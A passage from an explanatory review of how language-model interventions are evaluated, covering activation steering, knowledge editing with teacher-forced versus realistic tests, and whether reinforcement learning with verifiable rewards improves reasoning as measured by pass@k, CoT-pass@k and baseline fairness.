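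The judge also rates only what its instructions cover. SteerScope uses the AxBench instructions, which tell the judge to rate relevance by topic, regardless of whether the response is informative. A fluent response on the right topic can get full marks even if everything in it is false. This is a good reason to include tests with known answers, as Yang and colleagues and Sprejer and colleagues did.

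These studies are also limited by the size of the models they tested. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Hao and colleagues found that steering degraded a 70B model's coherence much more slowly than an 8B model's, and Sprejer and colleagues also describe the larger model as more robust.

Auto Steer lowered the accuracy of both the 8B and 70B models, but which one it harmed more depends on how the effect is measured. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points in the 8B model and 12.1 in the 70B model. But the share of wrong answers grew by a larger factor in the 70B model, from 14.5% to 26.6% (1.8 times as many), than in the 8B model, from 35.9% to 53.7% (1.5 times as many).

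Larger models may also follow prompts better, which makes prompting harder to beat. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, prompting's AxBench score rose from 0.731 to 1.075, and A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.045.

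## Does editing a fact into a model's weights work?

A weight edit changes the model permanently, unlike steering. Researchers have often reported success rates close to 100% for such edits, but in a test closer to ordinary use, the average drops below 40% and one of the highest-scoring methods comes last.

### What an edit should achieve

Suppose a model gives the wrong name when someone asks "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and a developer edits it to answer "Horacio Coppola". Researchers usually check three things:

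- Reliability, or efficacy: the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- Generalization: it also gives the new answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality, or specificity: its answers to unrelated questions, such as when London's clock tower was built, stay the same.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes three common ways to score an answer. Token accuracy is the share of the right answer's tokens that the model ranks first at their positions. The comparison score counts a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write something else. The third method lets the model write freely and searches the text for the new answer.

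Three methods were tested on GPT-J with 16 edits at a time from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for models to adopt. MEMIT changes the weights of several layers. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and put the new facts in the prompt.

| Method | Comparison score | Token accuracy | Answer found in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | **86.6%** | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
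| All new facts in the prompt | 79.4% | **39.1%** | **51.1%** |
| Most relevant facts in the prompt | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| No edit | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |

Of the four methods, MEMIT ranks first on the comparison score and last on token accuracy. The team that developed MEMIT also created CounterFact and chose the comparison score for that benchmark.

On another dataset, RippleEdits, all four methods beat the unedited GPT-J on token accuracy but did worse than it when the model wrote freely. RippleEdits deliberately includes questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so an edit can easily lower the score.

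Searching free text for the expected answer also produces errors. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. In a sample of 200 prompts, the search agreed with human raters 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. A judge model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better, at 90% to 96%.

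### How teacher forcing works

Researchers usually measure token accuracy with teacher forcing, which means the test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens instead of the ones it chose. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edit failed and the model would answer "Albert Einstein". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.

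1. The test gives the model the question. The model's most probable next token is "Albert", which is wrong.
2. The test discards "Albert" and adds "Wilhelm" to the question. The most probable next token is now "Conrad", which is right.
3. The test adds "Conrad". The most probable next token is "Röntgen", which is right.

The model scores 2 out of 3, or 67%, although a user would have seen "Albert Einstein". In ordinary use the model continues from its own tokens, so one mistake can lead to another.

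Teacher forcing can inflate the score of a partly wrong answer, but not a perfect score. If the model ranks every right token first given the correct earlier tokens, it will also produce the whole answer by itself, as long as it always picks its most probable token.

Teacher forcing also inflates the baseline. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored three newer editing methods in three ways on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

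| | Teacher forcing | Exact match, no teacher forcing | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

AlphaEdit gained 50 points over the unedited model with teacher forcing, 60 with exact match and 50 with the judge. Although its high score with teacher forcing was misleading, the improvement was real. RLEdit's gain, however, fell from 48 points with teacher forcing to 25 with the judge.

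### A test closer to ordinary use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test with a more realistic one. The two tests differ in four parts:

| Part | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Length | Cut at the length of the right answer | Ends at a natural stop, such as a full stop or a new line |
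| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | A judge model marks the answer right or wrong |

The researchers tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, leaving out one method on Llama-3 because it doesn't work with that model. They used two established datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and built a third, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three well-known question-answering tests. For QAEdit, they used only the questions that each model had got wrong, and they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

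Average reliability fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Since the unedited models had failed all of the QAEdit questions, 38.9% is still a big improvement. Both tests indicate that editing helped, but they disagree about how much it helped and which method is best. These are the QAEdit results for Llama-2:

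| Method | How it works | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes on the new answer | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| WISE | Keeps edits in a second memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Stores edits outside the original weights | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| ROME | Changes the weights of one layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEND | Uses another network to predict the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| MEMIT | Changes the weights of several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |

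In the usual test, GRACE beats MEMIT by 5 points. In the realistic test, MEMIT wins by 54 points.

### What caused the drop?

Yang and colleagues also varied the four parts separately, using Llama-3 and 3,000 of the questions. In the table below, each row changes one more part of the test:

| | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
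| + instruction in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| + no teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| + judge model | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| + natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Dropping teacher forcing lowers the average of the five methods by 19 points here, and the natural stop lowers it by 20. But the size of each effect depends on the other parts. Without the instruction, dropping teacher forcing lowers the average by only 4 points, and the natural stop lowers it by 61. The models had mostly learned to reproduce the right answer but kept generating text after it.

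Yang and colleagues give this as the main reason for GRACE's collapse. Without the instruction, the judge accepted 99.2% of GRACE's answers when the test cut them at the right length, but only 30.1% when the model wrote until a natural stop. The extra text repeated the answer, went off topic or added something false. For example, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

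This explains only part of GRACE's result. With the instruction in the prompt, the judge accepted 0.3% of GRACE's answers even when the test cut them at the right length. GRACE retrieves a stored edit when a new question resembles the original one, and one extra line before the question apparently prevented this retrieval.

### Is the stricter score fair?

The judge is instructed to reject any answer that repeats itself, even if the answer is right, so "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" counts as a failure although the user would learn the right name. This standard is reasonable for testing whether the edited model is ready to use, but too harsh for testing whether the edit changed the fact, because a better stopping rule might remove the repetition without changing the weights. Some of the extra text may also have little to do with editing, since base models such as Mistral-7B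 often keep writing after they have answered a question.

Gu and colleagues also argue that judging a long text against a short answer introduces bias. The right answers in these datasets usually have fewer than five tokens, while some tests let the model write up to 512.

Scoring the answer and the text after it separately would help. Pohl and colleagues asked human raters to judge only the first answer the model gave. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a judge that gives scores from 0 to 5. In one example, the model begins with the edited fact, then retracts it and returns to the old one, and the response scores 0. This seems fair, since the user ends up with the wrong answer.

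Even a correct answer in free text can make an edit look better than it is. When Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old answer, the new one and "uncertain", the models often failed to choose the new answer, even when they had produced it in free text. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models also tend to give the new answer when the question is negated. For example, if an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model shouldn't answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle isn't. An edit that only links the subject to the new answer would pass the usual tests but fail this one.

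### A thousand edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a developer may need to edit the same model many times. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and then tested all of them. Average reliability in the realistic test was about 9%. Most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. ROME, which had reached 58.5% on Llama-2 with single edits, fell to 0.1%.

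FT-M did a lot of damage to the models' answers to unrelated questions, though. Its locality in the realistic test was 7% on Llama-2, 20% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama-3. GRACE's locality was 100% on all three, but that means little because its reliability was only about 2%.

The order and grouping of edits matter too. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, and FT-M did best when it made them one by one. But neither method got above 30% on Llama-3 after 1,000 edits, however the edits were grouped.

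Newer methods cope better with many edits. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used Yang and colleagues' realistic test, with and without the instruction. Their method limits the edit to changes in the weights that should hardly affect the model's other abilities. They checked those abilities with separate tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With edits from ZsRE, the results were:

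| | Reliability, with instruction | Reliability, without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit scores highest in every column here, but not on every dataset. On WikiBigEdit, it beat AlphaEdit 77.0% to 72.9% when the prompt included the instruction, but lost 28.4% to 73.9% without it. So one line in the prompt can reverse the ranking even in the stricter test.

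### Did the edit damage other knowledge?

Locality scores usually compare the edited model's answers with the answers in a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the unedited model gave those answers. They put 2,000 of the ZsRE locality questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model compare its responses with the dataset's answers. Only 33% matched. For the other 67%, the test compares the edited model's answer with one that the model didn't give before the edit.

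Token accuracy hardly showed the problem, at 40.6% on the questions where the model's answer matched the dataset and 37.6% on the rest. Teacher forcing is a likely reason, because once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

Stricter scoring doesn't solve this. When Liu and colleagues required every token to match, the unedited model scored only 0.5%, even on questions where its answer agreed with the dataset. A correct answer could fail because the model wrote "MIT" instead of the full name or put the answer in a sentence.

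The comparison score, which was tested on CounterFact, has the opposite fault. Because it uses a threshold, it misses any change that doesn't put the new answer ahead of the old one.

### Comparing the model before and after

Liu and colleagues propose to leave out the dataset's answers and compare the edited model with the unedited one. For each unrelated question, they take both models' probabilities for the first token of the answer and calculate the KL divergence:

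KL = Σ p(t) × ln[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the unedited model's probability for token t, q(t) is the edited model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the edit changed nothing, KL is 0. They also report the top-k overlap, the share of the unedited model's k most probable tokens that remain in the edited model's top k.

These measures detect changes that the older scores miss. After 2,000 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, the model's most probable first token was the same as before on only 43.6% of unrelated questions. Token accuracy on those questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, which by itself would suggest that the edits had improved the model's other knowledge.

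The ranking of methods changes too. On ZsRE, Adaedit and PMET had the highest token accuracy of the ten methods Liu and colleagues tested, about 48%, but kept the same top token on only about 14% and 13% of questions. MEMIT had a lower token accuracy, 43.3%, but kept the same top token on 46.0% of questions.

The new measures also gave more consistent rankings of the ten methods. The rank correlation between ZsRE and CounterFact averaged 0.82 for the new measures and 0.10 for the old ones.

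This approach measures how much the model's answers change, but not whether they get worse. Suppose the unedited model gives one answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the edit swaps the two probabilities. KL is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = 0.21, and the top-1 overlap is 0. Both values are the same whether the edit replaced a right answer with a wrong one or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues compare only the first token, so a harmless change of style can also look like damage. If the unedited model begins "The actor was Hugo Weaving" and the edited model begins "Hugo Weaving", the top token has changed even though the answer is the same. This might explain part of the result for MEMIT, since training on 2,000 short answers could teach a model to answer more briefly.

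KL and top-k overlap are therefore best used as warnings that something changed. To find out whether the change did harm, researchers could count the questions that the model answered correctly before the edit but incorrectly after it, and also run general tests like those in CrispEdit.

### How far have researchers adopted the stricter tests?

Editing papers from 2026 vary a lot in how they test edits. Ikram and colleagues use the realistic test for their main results and put the teacher-forcing results in an appendix. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the usual efficacy, generalization and specificity scores to stay consistent with earlier work. In November, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still counted an edit as successful if the new answer had the highest probability.

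Other papers have changed only part of the test. *HoReN* (2026) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) let the model write its own tokens, but keep the output to about the length of the expected answer. Neither test would detect a model that answers correctly and then keeps writing nonsense, which was the most common failure in Yang and colleagues' study when the model was given no instruction.

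Several papers have adopted better locality measures while keeping older measures of success. *KLOD* (2026) still measures success with teacher forcing, but compares the edited model's predictions on unrelated questions with those of the unedited model. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and top-k overlap to the usual locality score. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, measures the change in token probabilities instead of checking whether answers match, because matching did not show differences between methods.

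Reporting the older teacher-forced scores alongside scores for answers the model writes itself makes it easier to compare a paper with earlier ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) does this for its method, GLIME, after a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit scored 98.6% and GLIME scored 95.8%. When the model wrote its own answers, AlphaEdit scored 20.1% and GLIME scored 77.2%.

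## Does reinforcement learning make a model better at reasoning?

Like knowledge editing, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but it is meant to improve performance on a whole kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. It usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can also solve problems that the original couldn't. Their answers depend on how many attempts they allow and whether they check the reasoning.

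### Training on automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs tests on the model's code. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a problem, say eight.
2. The program gives each response a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
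3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of the adjustment depends on each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program grades each response without checking the reasoning that led to its answer. If two of the eight responses are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

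The model before this training is called the base model, and it is the usual baseline.

### What pass@k measures

The measure at the center of the dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. Researchers don't know p, so they let the model make n attempts, count the c right ones and calculate

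pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and the fraction is the share of those choices without a right answer. With 10 attempts, one of them right, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. Putting p = 1/10 into the simpler formula gives 41%. On average, the formula with C is right and the simpler one is too low.

Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.1. After training, it solves 40% of the problems with probability 0.9 each and never solves the rest.

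| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 40.0% |

Training raised the model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@5, so training must have helped on some problems and hurt on others.

When k is large, pass@k gives almost all the weight to problems the model rarely solves. If the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt falls from 1% to 0, pass@1 on that problem falls by 1 point and pass@256 falls by 92. If the chance rises from 50% to 90%, pass@1 rises by 40 points and pass@256 barely changes.

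### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics tests used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had the same prompt and the same limit on response length as its trained version.

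The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and physics, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that as one model trained, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning makes right answers more likely but doesn't add new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

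A simpler explanation would be that training makes a model's responses more alike, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would guess the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems, so a high pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model can reason.

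Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) If d of n attempts meet both conditions,

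CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10 of 1,000 attempts but reasons soundly in only one of those 10. Its pass@100 is 65% and its CoT-pass@100 is 10%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. That was too many solutions for people to read, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. They calculated the results under three rules, which accepted a solution's reasoning if at least one verdict, a majority of verdicts, or all verdicts were favorable.

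The base model caught up with the trained model when measured by pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-pass@k at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier tests and absent on Minerva. The two AIME tests, where the advantage was clear, have only 60 problems between them.

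Wen and colleagues prove that checking only answers during training should still improve reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20%, and 30% of responses are sound. The average reward is then 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.0 for sound responses and −0.4 for faulty ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

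The proof covers the training problems and doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Even on the training problems, improvement was slow. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those right answers still came from flawed reasoning.

The two studies' checks are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues had people read solutions to only a few dozen problems and check whether the model had produced any sound ones. Wen and colleagues covered every problem but relied on a small judge model, and CoT-pass@k also depends on how often sound solutions occur.

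Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation because code has to pass a set of tests. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) found it too in *Flat-RLVR*, after training a small model with GRPO and testing it on short programming tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which training improved pass@k even at k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on a newer programming test. Faulty reasoning may therefore explain the crossover on AIME, but not every crossover.

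### When do the curves have to cross?

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) works out when a crossover is mathematically unavoidable. In Liu's theory, a language model picks one of several strategies at random, and each strategy works on some problems. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, and τ grows as training continues. Training therefore shifts probability toward strategies that work on many problems and away from the rest.

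If training raises pass@1, two conditions together guarantee that the base model wins at large k:

- Each strategy is the only one that works on some of the problems.
- The problems that are hardest for the base model can be solved only by strategies whose success rate over all problems is below the base model's accuracy.

For example, suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems and strategy B solves the other 30%. The base model uses A 80% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. Accuracy rises from 62% to 69.6%, but pass@10 falls from 96.8% to 72.9%, because the model now rarely uses B.

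The curves don't have to cross if only the first condition holds. Suppose the base model uses A 20% of the time, so A's problems are the hardest for it. If training raises A's share to 80%, accuracy rises from 38% to 62% and the trained model leads at every k, even though its success rate on B's problems falls from 80% to 20%. But if training continues until A's share is 99%, the base model leads from k = 4 on.

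Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but this follows largely from the theory's assumption that training only changes how often the model uses its existing strategies. Whether real training can create new strategies is an empirical question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a project that used much longer training and reported solutions that sampling from the base model didn't produce.

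### Which problems does training lose?

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the crossover to borderline problems. Zhou defines these as problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. The base model's success rate on them is therefore between about 0.2% and 10%.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer.

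Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times, using different random seeds, and tested it on competition problems:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Over all problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between seeds (0.7). On borderline problems alone, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The exact size of that drop is uncertain, because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost borderline problems but only 201 lost problems of any kind, and doesn't explain the difference.

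The last row of the table shows a remedy. For each training problem, Zhou sampled eight responses from the base model. If none was right, the algorithm replaced the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the base model on that problem. This improved the results at every k and put the trained model ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts.

Liu interprets this as a delay in the crossover. On this view, ordinary GRPO was inefficient, so a better method could improve results at both small and large k, but the base model would still do better at some even larger k. That may be true, but a crossover at thousands of attempts would matter to very few users.

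Kim and colleagues counted the problems that a model forgot and the ones it newly solved. They gave a 1.5B model 256 attempts at each problem before and after GRPO, and averaged the results over five mathematics tests:

| | Trained model solves it | Trained model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 57.7% | 6.3% |
| Base model doesn't | 5.4% | 30.6% |

The share of problems solved fell by only 0.9 points after training, from 64.0% to 63.1%, although 11.7% of problems switched between solved and unsolved. Some of these switches must be luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so two runs of the same model would often give different results. The 5.4% of problems that only the trained model solved are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that a trained model solves only what its base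 model could. Kim and colleagues give no error bars for these counts.

### Which question does each measure answer?

Someone who asks a model once and uses the answer should look at pass@1. In most of these experiments, training improved it.

Pass@k is useful to people who let a model try many times and keep whatever works. The relevant k is the number of attempts they can run. They also need a way to recognize a right answer, such as tests for a program. A user who gets 256 different answers to a mathematics problem and can't tell which is right gains nothing from a high pass@256.

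CoT-pass@k measures whether the model can produce sound reasoning. This matters to a student who wants to learn how to solve the problem, or to anyone who has to rely on the model's argument because there is no answer key.

A user who makes several attempts at each problem can use both models. In the invented example with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, ten attempts by the base model solve 65% of problems and ten by the trained model solve 40%. One attempt by the trained model and nine by the base model together solve 75%.

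None of the three measures directly shows whether a model has learned a new way of reasoning. A success rate that rises from one in a million to one in two looks like a new ability at any k that is practical to test, even if the base model could in principle have found the solution. The experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much longer training of the leading companies' models.

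### Were the base models' scores too low?

A gain from reinforcement learning is the difference between the trained model's score and the base model's, so it can look large because the base model's score is too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base models' scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with official scores for the same models. According to Lyu's summary of the essay in *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), most of the papers reported scores below the official ones, partly because of answer format and the software that reads the answers.

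Suppose a paper reports that training raised accuracy from 45% to 62%, but the base model's official score is 60%. Measured against the official score, the gain shrinks from 17 points to 2. This comparison may also be unfair, since the official score may come from a better prompt that would help the trained model too. The best solution is to run both models again under the same conditions.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much test conditions affect a model's score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. They ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on this test varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8.

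In tests of published models under standard conditions, reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain to models that had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. It helped more when developers applied it directly to base models, but the resulting models often still performed worse than the instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. A developer choosing a model to use would need to compare the trained model with the instruction-tuned version as well as with the base model.

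Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. This reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. With only 30 questions, a non-significant result is therefore still weak evidence that training didn't help.

### Giving both models the same number of attempts

Some comparisons also allow the trained model more attempts than the base model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@5 is 41%, so comparing the two would show a 31-point gain without any training. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, k, for both models, with the same prompts and settings.

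They also retested published trained models, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Of 14 published scores, eight were higher than in the new test and six were lower. The largest difference was for Open-RS3, a 1.5B model, which had a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but scored 30.9% in the new test. These comparisons show that published scores are unreliable, but they don't include the base models, so they can't show how much of each reported gain from training remains on retesting.

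A model can also score higher just by answering more questions. On a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained with reinforcement learning, left only 81. Tu and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the questions both models answered. It rose from 27.5% for V3 to 34.6% for R1, so the improvement did not come only from answering more questions.

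Tu and colleagues also checked whether models had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem's text. It still produced the right answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, a common mathematics test, but to none in AIME 2025. It had probably memorized much of MATH-500. Memorization affects pass@k too, because a base model that has memorized an answer may well recall it in one of 256 attempts, even if it can't solve the problem.

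### How much of the gain is answer format?

Developers often train a model on mathematics and then report that it also improved on other subjects. Lyu examined whether the models had learned to answer better or only to put their answers where the scoring software reads them.

During training, models learn to put the final answer in a box, using a standard formatting command. Base models more often write something like "The correct answer is B". Lyu ran Qwen2.5-7B and a trained version on 500 multiple-choice science questions and scored the same outputs in several ways:

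| Where the software looks for the answer | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or a clear statement in the text (Lyu's rules) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for any option letter in the text | +1.0 points |
| Only on a line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Every row uses the same outcome, items and models, but the gain ranges from very large to slightly negative. Lyu notes that even the 9.8-point gain is too high, because Lyu's rules missed some of the base model's answers.

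Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with grading software from public repositories and 4.0 points with Lyu's rules. So 82% of the larger gain came from answer format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to box the answer.

This result doesn't apply to all reasoning gains. On the mathematics tests with written answers, the base and trained models both boxed nearly all of their answers, so software that reads only the box gave practically the same gain as Lyu's rules. For a pair of 32B models, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain on the multiple-choice tests. Lyu also used different prompts from those in the published evaluations, so the 82% does not estimate how much developers have overstated their results.

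### What a single word can do

A base model with a simple change to its output is a stronger baseline than the plain base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several such changes on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its responses with "Alright", so they forced the base model to do the same. This alone raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%, producing about 35% of the gain from training.

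They also let the base model write the response but substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from a small number of choices, though each one also influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards.

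At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. A system can thus have both the base model's variety and most of the trained model's accuracy. The combination doesn't save compute over training, though, because it needs the trained model and has to run both models for every token.

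## Which measure should decide when measures disagree?

The usual answer from statistics is to decide first how bad each kind of error is, then use the measure that weights errors accordingly. When two measures disagree about an intervention, they weight its errors differently, and the person using the model can often tell which weighting is closer to their own.

### Why no forecast is best under every measure

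Suppose a shop sells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 units of a product on five days, and has to use the same forecast for each day.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| 4 (the mean) | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The median has the lowest absolute error because it has as many days above it as below. The mean has the lowest squared error. Squaring gives large misses more influence, so raising the forecast from 2 to 3 cuts the squared error on the busiest day from 121 to 100, which outweighs the increases on the quiet days.

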